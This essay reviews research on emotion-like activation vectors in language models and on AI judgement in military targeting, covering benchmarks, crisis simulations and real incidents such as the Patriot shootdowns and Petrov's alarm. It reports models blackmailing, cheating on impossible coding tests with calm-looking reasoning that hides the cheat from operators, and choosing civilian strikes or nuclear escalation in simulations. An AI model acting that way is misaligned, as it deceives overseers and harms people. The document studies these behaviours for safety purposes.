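In the cheating test, the model has to write code for a set of tests that no honest solution can pass. One task is to add up lists of up to 100,000 numbers within a ten-thousandth of a second. The numbers in the test lists happen to be evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula gives the right totals fast enough. In one run, the model's code checked only ten entries before using the formula, so it could give wrong totals for other lists without warning.

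The team steered with vectors 5% as large as the average activations, with these results:

| Steering | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The effect on cheating was similar across seven impossible tasks. The cheating rate rose from about 5% when the team greatly weakened "desperate" to about 70% when they greatly strengthened it. The same change to "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

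During one ordinary programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model registered how much of its token budget it had used. A similar state might lead a drone running on such a model, with a low battery and an unfinished mission, to accept weaker evidence that the man by the road was a fighter, even though no designer had told it to.

Weakening the model's "calm" vector made it write outbursts in capital letters. When its "desperate" vector was strengthened, however, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so its operators might not notice. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore proposes monitoring the vectors for early warning of bad behaviour. It also warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to hide them.

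Strengthening a model's positive emotion vectors does not reliably improve its behavior. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Strengthening "angry" a little increased it, but strengthening it a lot made Alex expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. The blackmail rate fell, although the conduct was arguably worse. Strengthening "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more likely to agree with users' implausible claims, e.g. that their paintings predicted disasters, while weakening these vectors made it blunter and harsher. Strengthening "calm" would therefore not be enough to make a drone responsible, because the drone might then accept a commander's mistaken claim that the farmer was a fighter.

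### Whose emotion it is

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns of behaviour "functional emotions" and stress that they "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". The model represents emotions in much the same way whether they belong to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. When the model plays Alex, it may be no more desperate than an actor in a desperate role. But a model with access to email could send a real threat, and the effect on the recipient would be much the same whether the desperation belonged to the model or to its character.

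The vectors mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the current passage, rather than a lasting mood. If the assistant writes a sad story, the "sad" vector is active during the story and may then subside. The team looked for a pattern that tracked a character's emotion even when that emotion was irrelevant to the text, but found nothing convincing. They acknowledged that the model might store such information in a less obvious form and retrieve it when needed.

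### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found evidence of such storage. They made a single valence vector by taking a model's average activations on passages about contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and subtracting its average activations on passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread. They then told the model that it was in one of two "zones" with meaningless names, such as N1 and W6, and asked it to write about its experience there. The model visited each zone six times. Berg and Kaiser steered it with the vector in one zone only, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in.

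Models tended to choose the zone more often after positive steering and less often after negative steering. This is not surprising, because negative steering had made them describe oppressive silence and flickering lights, and those descriptions were still in their context when they chose. Berg and Kaiser call this the text channel.

A model also keeps its intermediate results for each word in a store called the key-value cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. Steering changes these results as well as the words. To separate the two effects, Berg and Kaiser had the model choose once with its original cache and once after rereading the same conversation without steering. The words were identical, so any difference had to come from the cache. They measured preference by the choice margin,

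*m* = ln *p*(steered zone) − ln *p*(other zone)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Suppose that the steered zone gets 80% and the other 20% with the original cache, which is a margin of 1.39. After the unsteered rereading, the split is 70% to 30%, a margin of 0.85. The text would then account for 0.85 and the hidden state for the other 0.54.

The hidden state might still have mattered only in combination with words that steering had produced. To test this, Berg and Kaiser used a second design in which the model wrote all the descriptions without steering and was steered only while it reread the passages about one zone. The effect was about the same size. It was clear in five of seven openly available models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects. The effect reversed when the model was asked which zone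 to avoid, as expected if it had stored something good or bad about the zone.

The stored value seems to belong mainly to the zone. When the same passages described visits by Maya, steering moved the model's own choice about as much, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The model also predicted that Sam, who had never been to either zone, would prefer the better one. This resembles Borotschnig's proposal to store an emotional label with each remembered event, except that nobody designed these models to do it. A drone could start avoiding a stretch of road in this way, and an investigator who read only its written log would not learn why.

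Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool to remove the steering from its next response, without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, 21% under half-strength negative steering, 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under random steering. In one of the turns when it used the tool, it also wrote that it had no personal experiences. It did not seek positive steering significantly more often than when it had received none. Its use of the tool looks like an animal escaping from something unpleasant, but the model could read its own gloomy output, and the experiment did not separate the effect of that text from the effect of the hidden state.

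Berg and Kaiser's results show that valence can influence a later choice without appearing in the text, though so far only in choices between meaningless zones. They do not claim that the models experience anything. It is not yet known whether unexpressed valence would also affect a choice with a life at stake.

### What models report and what they choose

Other researchers ask models how they feel instead of working with their activations. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four models, with 1,159 people in a game about fairness. One player divides 30 points between himself and another player. An observer with 10 points can then reduce the divider's points to zero. She gains nothing by doing so and loses a set number of her own points, which varies from 0 to 9.

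People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the cost rose. The models punished far more often, with odds about 12 times those for people for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The models' punishment jumped when the division went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as it became more unfair. The cost affected the models' decisions less than it affected people's.

Participants also rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. After Liu and colleagues controlled for cost, the correlation between feeling worse and punishing was 0.73 for o3-mini and 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.19 for people and 0.10 for the older GPT-3.5. To test for causation, they ran the game again without asking for ratings. Having to give a rating roughly doubled the odds of punishment, and this effect was larger in three of the four models than in people.

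This shows that reporting an emotion affects the decision, but the effect may come from the text itself. A model that has just written that it feels terrible about a division may punish to be consistent with what it wrote. The behaviour is also a poor example of responsible judgement. An observer who spends 9 of her 10 points to punish a division of 16–14 has reacted to a wrong without weighing how serious it is. A drone with this weakness would be bad at judging proportionality, because it might treat every fighter as worth attacking regardless of the harm caused.

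Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found a much weaker connection between ratings and choices. They asked ten models to rate, from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When models rated each amount separately, they often gave even small amounts nearly the maximum. Eight of the nine assistant-trained models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini-3-flash rated large gains at about 50 and large losses at only about −26.

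If the models had chosen according to these ratings, they should have gambled readily. But when they chose between a gamble and a certain amount, most of the difference between gains and losses disappeared. Five of the nine models took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. The models' ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than the sums of money did. The ratings explained choices best for kimi-k2.5 when it could see its earlier answers, but even then a separate analysis of each simulated participant's monetary preferences did at least as well.

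The two studies' results may differ because the models in the fairness game rated their feelings just before they chose, with the rating still in their context. Either way, a designer should not set *L*, the penalty for killing a farmer, by asking a model how bad it would feel to kill one, because the answer could depend on how she asks and be a poor predictor of what the model would do.

### Emotional scenes and emotional wording

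An emotional scene unrelated to a task seems to have only a small effect. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prompted four small models to imagine a scene that would make someone angry, anxious, sad or happy, and then to play Bechara's gambling task. Each model played in three designs that tracked past cards differently, with 18 runs for each configuration. On average, the emotion made no significant difference to how well the models played.

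Anger changed how the models played in some settings, but it did not consistently make their play better or worse. In the simplest design, an angry Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 cards earlier than usual. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even among twelve combinations of model and design. In the same design, however, anger made GPT-oss-20b explore more and settle later. In a different design, anger slowed GPT-oss-20b's recovery from a bad start.

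The emotion may have faded. Ho and colleagues presented the scene once, before the first card, and Sofroniew's team found that emotion vectors mostly reflect the current passage. While a soldier may stay angry all day, a model's anger may subside when the conversation turns to cards. That would protect people from a vengeful drone, but a drone that nearly hit a child might also be no more careful an hour later.

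Wording can matter more when the emotion is part of the case that a model has to judge. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 morally contested acts and added an emotion to each, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable the acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the average changes for three of them, with four human raters for comparison:

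| Rater | With a positive emotion | With a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Another set of cases grouped reasonable and unreasonable versions of the same claim. For example, someone might expect their boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their birthday, or because they have cheated on him. Adding a negative emotion made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable versions above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups, the highest rate of any model. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 3–4%. Larger models were generally steadier, so developers may already be overcoming this weakness.

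Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not make these systematic shifts, but the comparison is limited. The four people rated only 100 of the acts and disagreed considerably about the effect of negative emotions. Each person also saw all three versions of an act and may have tried to rate them consistently, whereas the models rated each version separately.

Some of the shifts may also have been reasonable, because the emotion belonged to the person describing the act and can be evidence about that person's motives. The models generally rated acts as more acceptable when the person felt remorse and less acceptable when the person felt relief, as a thoughtful person might. The study therefore shows that models respond to descriptions of emotion, sometimes too strongly, but it reveals little about whether a state of their own affects their judgement.

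### Influence and need

Alcohol influences driving, but nobody needs alcohol to drive. In the same way, adding "desperate" to a model and watching it turn to blackmail shows that the state can influence conduct, and leaves open whether the model needs any such state to behave well. To test for need, researchers have to weaken the state and see whether judgement suffers. Sofroniew and colleagues did weaken several vectors:

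| Weakened vector | What happened |
|---|---|
| "Desperate" | Blackmail and cheating fell |
| "Calm" | Blackmail and cheating rose |
| "Loving" | The model agreed less readily with implausible claims, but was harsher |
| "Nervous" | Blackmail rose, and the model expressed few moral reservations |

The result for "nervous" comes closest to supporting the view that agents need emotion-like valuation. In ordinary runs, the model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail, even when it went ahead. With the "nervous" state reduced, it confidently argued that blackmail was justified. Nervousness may have been holding it back, as Damasio thought somatic markers did in people.

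But subtracting a vector can do more than remove an emotion. Suppose that the model's activations contain 0.03 units of "nervous" and the steering subtracts 0.05. The result is −0.02, which may represent something like boldness. The model might then have behaved badly because it was bold, and might have behaved perfectly well with no nervousness at all. The same applies to "calm", since its opposite may be panic. A cleaner test would set the amount to exactly zero. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the emotion vector, scaled to a length of 1, the calculation is

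new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

where *h* · *v* is the amount of the emotion present. An experimenter could do this while a model judged a wide range of moral cases, and also while it did arithmetic. She could then repeat the test with random directions, as Berg and Kaiser did in their experiments, because any interference might make a model worse at everything. If removing "nervous" harmed its moral judgement much more than removing a random direction did, and left its arithmetic intact, the model probably relied on that state.

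If the model's judgement stayed intact after an experimenter removed some of its emotion directions, it might have a substitute for them. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model represents the speaker's emotions and the other person's emotions in nearly unrelated directions, so removing one set would leave the other. An experimenter would have to remove many directions together before concluding that the model's judgement doesn't depend on emotion-like states.

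Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive training stages and found that hidden valence hardly affected the earliest version's choices. The effect grew mainly during a stage in which the model learned to favour the better of two answers, although its representation of valence barely changed. If moral judgement improved at the same stage, it might be linked to valence's effect on choices, but the same training also changes much else, including how well a model follows instructions.

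If removing the state clearly impaired a model's judgement, that would show only that this one model relied on it. The same limit applies to the evidence from Damasio's patients, except that the model acquired its reliance by learning to predict what people write. It might use nervousness to recognise a bad idea because human writers describe nervous people hesitating over bad ideas. A targeting program trained only on images and scores for past decisions might have no "nervous" vector to remove, and researchers would have to test its judgement directly.

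## Tests and field records of how machines handle context

One way to test whether a system uses context is to change one fact and see whether its answer changes as it should. A wrong answer can have several causes. A drone might attack mourners carrying a stretcher because its camera never picked up the stretcher (a missing fact), because it detected the stretcher but treated it as irrelevant (misjudged relevance), or because it did not work out that a missile would kill the people carrying it (an ignored consequence). A better camera would fix only the first problem.

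### Changing one fact

*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, on 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. The two pictures in each pair differ in one detail. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four would cause offence because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". The models had to classify each picture as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral, and passed a pair only if they classified both pictures correctly. Random guessing would pass about 11% of the pairs. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 25.3%, and GPT-5.2 passed 22.7%.

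When the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5.2 passed 45.3% of the pairs, so some of its errors had come from failing to get the facts from the pictures. It failed the rest even with the facts spelled out, either because it did not know the custom or because it did not recognise that the custom applied. People may find some of these customs obscure too, since fewer than four in ten candidate pairs survived checks that included agreement among local annotators. A drone would need similar knowledge to recognise that mourners firing into the air at a funeral are following a custom.

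Other tests change facts whose moral weight is debatable. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into relatives. Most of these changes made the 22 models between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas shifted in the same direction. They responded most to relatives (12 points) and least to benefits (8 points), whereas most models responded most to benefits.

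Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since a parent might be justified in doing more for her own child than for a stranger. But a drone should not accept a higher risk of killing the farmer because someone has described the soldiers' screams, which give no information about who he is. Sauter and Schirmer also found that models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. A designer therefore could not use a good score on a fixed set of cases to judge how easily context could sway a model.

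### Noise, surface cues and consequences

Real scenes also contain many details that don't matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) asked people and six language models to identify what was morally important in short stories, and had other people compare their answers. The models did at least as well as people on stories from published research. But on twelve new stories that buried the important facts among trivial ones, three of the models did significantly worse than people. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer.

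Newer models seem harder to distract. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 1,000 cases, with and without irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated conversations, and compared the moral considerations each model listed. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between lists with and without the distractions was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

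This is encouraging, but a high average could hide the loss of one crucial item. A list that included the rifle, the road and the patrol but left out the man's raised hands would still closely resemble the complete list. Kilov and colleagues also warn that stability is not enough for moral sensitivity, since a model could keep giving the same generic answer.

Models that work with pictures can be easier to mislead. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) tested them on instructions that are safe in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, putting the items on a counter into a jar is safe if the items are sweets, but dangerous if they are laundry detergent pods and the jar is labelled for children. The researchers then drew coloured circles on the pictures without changing anything else. To mislead a model, they circled the dangerous object in white and harmless ones in red.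 These attacks worked well, but automatically marking the real hazards helped only a little. The dangerous object was still visible, so the models seem to have misjudged its relevance.

Models also miss consequences that nobody points out. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), which tested 13 vision-language models, Gemini-3-Pro completely missed the hazard in 29.7% of cases. Giving models a written safety policy for each category of hazard typically cut the failure rate by at least 20%, and Gemma-3-12B then failed in only 2.9% of cases. The models could evidently recognise many of these hazards when told to look for them.

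*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) uses the term "consequence-blindness" for a related weakness, in which a model responds to how dangerous a request sounds and neglects the consequences of its answer. Such a model may refuse a harmless request that uses alarming words and help with a harmful one that uses innocent words.

### The law of war in written scenarios

Knowing the law of war is different from recognising when it applies. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question on what force proportionality allows a unit to use in self-defence. The question states that the unit has identified hostile intent and that proportionality is the relevant principle, so the model only has to recall the doctrine.

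Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, set a more demanding test. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a plan of action. The scenarios included human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. For each legal constraint, AI judges used checklists written by military lawyers to record whether the plan complied and whether the model had mentioned the constraint. These are the results for six of the models:

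| Model | Complied with the constraint | Mentioned the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% |

Models that mentioned more constraints also complied with more of them. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to recognise a constraint rather than knowingly breaking it. The smallest models often approved strikes on hospitals without any sign of recognising that hospitals were protected. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because larger models would probably do better on both measures. But compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points when five of the models reasoned step by step first, which made them more likely to mention the law. Since the scenarios already contained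 the facts, many of the failures to recognise a constraint probably came from misjudging which facts were relevant. The larger models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when balancing several objectives.

The team then deleted sentences from the scenarios and scored the military quality of each plan from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when they deleted 40% of the sentences, and to 0.52 when they deleted 60%. Replacing 40% of the information with conflicting reports reduced its score to 0.48. When important facts were missing, the models did not reliably wait or ask for more information, as a careful officer might. If the scenario no longer mentioned terrain or nearby civilians, they often just compared the number of troops on each side. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

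Small differences between the scores mean little because three of the tested models also served as judges, and the judging was imperfect. In a check on 27 scenarios, individual models using the lawyers' checklists agreed with human experts about 89% of the time. The gap between the scores of the largest and smallest models is too wide for flaws in the judging to explain.

### Simulated crises

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, in which the models made a series of decisions in an invented conflict. Newer models have since replaced all three. All three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. On Drinkall's scale of simulated casualties, the average civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late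 ones. The models may have given less weight to civilian deaths as the crisis got worse, much like the soldier who valued the farmer's life less after an ambush.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a secret action. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to launching nuclear weapons. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

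Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but 33% of those with a deadline. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. A deadline is relevant to a player trying to win, so the models were responding to context. If they made a mistake, it was probably giving too little weight to the consequences of nuclear war.

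They may also have been treating the simulated crisis as a game. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study made the decision when it appeared as a move in an academic game. Simulations are therefore an uncertain guide to what a model would do in a real crisis. A model might also mistake a real crisis for a simulation.

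Most of these tests also lack an enemy who adapts. Payne's models played against other models, which could act only within the rules of the game. The misleading circles and conflicting reports imitate deception, but a real enemy would watch what the drone did and keep changing the scene until it failed.

Novelty is even harder to test, because researchers can write cases that are new to a model but can't include kinds of surprise they haven't thought of. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but the remaining ones all came from past wars.

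### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Field records include real enemies and surprises. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them. It can recommend an attack to its operators or, in automatic mode, fire by itself.

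According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet's flight path fitted the criteria for such missiles, which were broad because they covered types from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the specific threat from Iraq. The Tornado also failed to answer the coded radio signal that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly, probably because of a power failure.

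The machine therefore lacked both a fact about this aircraft and an understanding of the war it was in. It could not take into account that a jet approaching Kuwait from Iraq might be on its way home. The operators could in principle have supplied this context, but much of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Waiting might have saved two lives, since the board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

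On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire on its own.

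A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It criticised how crews ran the system largely automatically, which might have suited a heavy missile attack but was unsuitable with so many friendly aircraft in the sky.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

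Petrov knew several things that the computers' analysis did not include. He expected a real American attack to involve a great many missiles, because launching only five would invite retaliation without destroying the Soviet arsenal. The computers could detect what looked like a launch, but they could not assess whether such an attack made sense. Petrov also knew that the satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. Operators looking at the satellite images could not see any launch, and ground radar later found no missiles.

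Petrov's case better supports the need for contextual understanding in such decisions than the need for emotion, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for emotion. He told *The Washington Post* in 1999 that he had had "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also gave reasons, and the feeling may have been how he noticed those reasons under pressure. Fear could just as easily have made him believe the alarm, especially since tensions were high and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

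An engineer could now program a computer to distrust a warning of only a few missiles unless radar confirms it. That rule would have worked in 1983, but it might fail if an enemy began with a small strike on the country's leaders. Petrov thought there was about a 50 percent chance that the alarm was real, so he was also lucky to be right.

### The Vincennes in 1988

Knowing the context can also lead people to disastrous mistakes. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, it was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had heard warnings that Iran might attack from the air. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by Iranian fighter jets. A sailor checked a list of commercial flights but did not find this one, which had left late.

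Misreading the altitude was only one of the crew's several mistakes. The airliner was inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, but a crew member reported a military code, which investigators thought had probably come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had given accurate data, and it attributed much of the error to the scenario fulfilment that Arkin warns about.

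David Carlson, who commanded the nearby USS Sides, wrote in 1989 that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. He knew about the fighting too but was not in the middle of it. Petrov had doubted a false alarm because of his beliefs about how a war would start, but the Vincennes crew accepted one because of what they believed about the battle.

### The successes nobody counts

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong or very nearly did. Nobody knows how many times Patriot crews noticed a mistaken classification and held their fire, or how many times they would have been wrong to overrule the machine. Without those numbers, two shootdowns are hard to interpret. If Patriot had classified 1,000 friendly aircraft as threats and the crews had corrected 998 of the errors, human supervision would have worked very well. Two corrections out of four errors would suggest that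 it worked badly.

Successful automation also attracts little attention. Israel's Iron Dome has intercepted thousands of rockets. It predicts where each one will land and normally does not fire at those heading for open ground. Its record is evidence about that narrow task, but not about a drone watching armed men on a road.

### Drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, electronic jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides have responded with software that can finish an attack without the link. Typically, the pilot selects a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of attacks that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%.

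A drone like this relies on the pilot's judgement, which may be out of date by the time it strikes. If it loses its link 500 metres from a vehicle and flies at 20 metres per second, it hits 25 seconds later. If the crew climb out with their hands up in that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack, and software that only follows the vehicle's shape will not detect the surrender.

The developer of the Ukrainian Saker Scout told *New Scientist* in 2023 that the drone could find and attack 64 types of Russian military object by itself and had done so on a small scale. Outsiders could not easily check this claim. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone called the V2U carried a computer that let it search for and select targets. Investigators can identify such hardware in wreckage, but they usually cannot tell from it whether a person or the computer selected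 the target on a particular flight.

Videos have the same limitation, because an attack looks much the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Mission logs might show which one did, but armed forces rarely publish them. Anews reported after the treaty conference in Geneva that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks. A government could therefore overstate human control, or a manufacturer could overstate its weapon's autonomy. Researchers also cannot calculate how often autonomous attacks go wrong without knowing which attacks were autonomous.

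### Software that proposes targets

Even when a person approves every attack, the decision may depend mostly on software. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported on a system called Lavender, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. By their account, officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases but sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mainly checking that he was a man.

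The errors they described came from missing context. Lavender could flag police officers, civil defence workers or relatives of militants because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. It could also flag a person whose phone had once belonged to a militant. Someone who knew the neighbourhood might have recognised such a mistake, but an officer was unlikely to find it in 20 seconds. As with the Patriot crew, human approval added little because the people giving it had neither the time nor the information to disagree.

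The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. People outside the military cannot easily check either version, because they would need to know what information each officer had, how long he spent on it and how often he rejected a recommendation.

### What developers say about reliability

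In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over how it could use Anthropic's models, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that current frontier AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence, but argued that without proper oversight, nobody could rely on them to exercise the judgement that professional soldiers show. His objection did not depend on whether a machine can feel.

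OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly afterwards. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, and argued that this restriction, the contract and existing law would together keep the models out of autonomous weapons. Both companies know their models better than outsiders do, but they were also defending their positions in a public dispute.

A drone that has lost its link cannot use a large model on a distant server, so it has to run a smaller one on board. The small models in the law-of-war test did much worse than the large ones. On a laptop, they averaged 26 to 31 seconds per decision, although Li and colleagues regarded five seconds as the limit for urgent combat decisions. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B reduced its average time to 17.1 seconds, but also reduced its compliance with the law of war from 31.0% to 7.5%.

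## The law of targeting and the design of lethal decision rules

Whatever software a drone carries, the people who send it have to obey the law of targeting. Most of that law is in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, although some of its rules also bind them as customary law. For the drone above the supply road, the main duties come to this:

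| Duty | What to perceive | What to predict | What to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the man belongs to the enemy's forces or is taking part in the fighting | Whether the missile will hit him and not somebody else | Nothing beyond the rule, since no military gain justifies aiming at a civilian |
| Presumption of civilian status | How much the evidence leaves open | Whether another look would settle it | How much worse it is to kill a civilian than to let a fighter go |
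| Protection of those who surrender or are wounded | A gesture, a wound, a loss of consciousness | Whether he will stay out of the fight | The life of an enemy who has stopped fighting |
| Proportionality | Who and what is near the target | The civilian harm and the military advantage | The harm relative to the advantage |
| Precautions | Whether anything has changed | What each weapon, angle and time of attack would do | Civilians' safety relative to delay and risk |

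### Distinction and doubt

An attacker may target an enemy soldier even while the soldier is asleep, but a civilian loses protection from attack only "for such time as" he takes a direct part in the fighting. Suppose a farmer buries a mine in the road one night, and the next afternoon a drone films him carrying a rifle while he tends his sheep. He was a lawful target while he was digging, but by the afternoon he is protected again. If he has joined an armed group as a regular fighter, however, then under guidance the ICRC published in 2009 an attacker could target him in the afternoon too. The footage would look the same in both cases, so the drone would need information about what he had been doing for weeks to tell them apart.

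Article 50 of the Protocol obliges attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but states disagree about how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status, but its law-of-war manual, revised in 2023, now tells commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. None of these texts expresses doubt as a number, which a program needs if it compares a probability with a threshold, though a soldier can decide without one.

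### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 protects an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is incapacitated by wounds or sickness, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on the island of Faylaka signalled their surrender to a small unarmed drone launched from an American battleship. The signal worked because people on the ship were watching the drone's pictures. If the drone had been an autonomous weapon, its software would have had to recognize the signal as a surrender.

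A better detector of fighters would not solve this problem, because the drone could correctly identify a man as an enemy fighter and still break the law by shooting him. A wounded man dragging himself across a field also moves much like a man creeping up on a patrol. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could violate the ban on giving "no quarter", which means fighting so that no enemy survives. A commander who sends a drone where enemies are likely to surrender, knowing that it can't recognise a surrender, has arguably left them no way to give up.

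### Precautions

Under Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

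"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A drone can wait more safely than a soldier, so the people who send it may have to verify more than a soldier under fire would. The duty to cancel an attack is harder to meet because a person or the drone has to detect the reason for cancelling, and once jamming cuts the drone's link to its pilot, only the drone can.

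### The dispute over proportionality

Proportionality depends on the word "excessive", which no treaty defines. In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Reasonably well-informed people may still disagree. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh military advantage against civilian injury in the same way.

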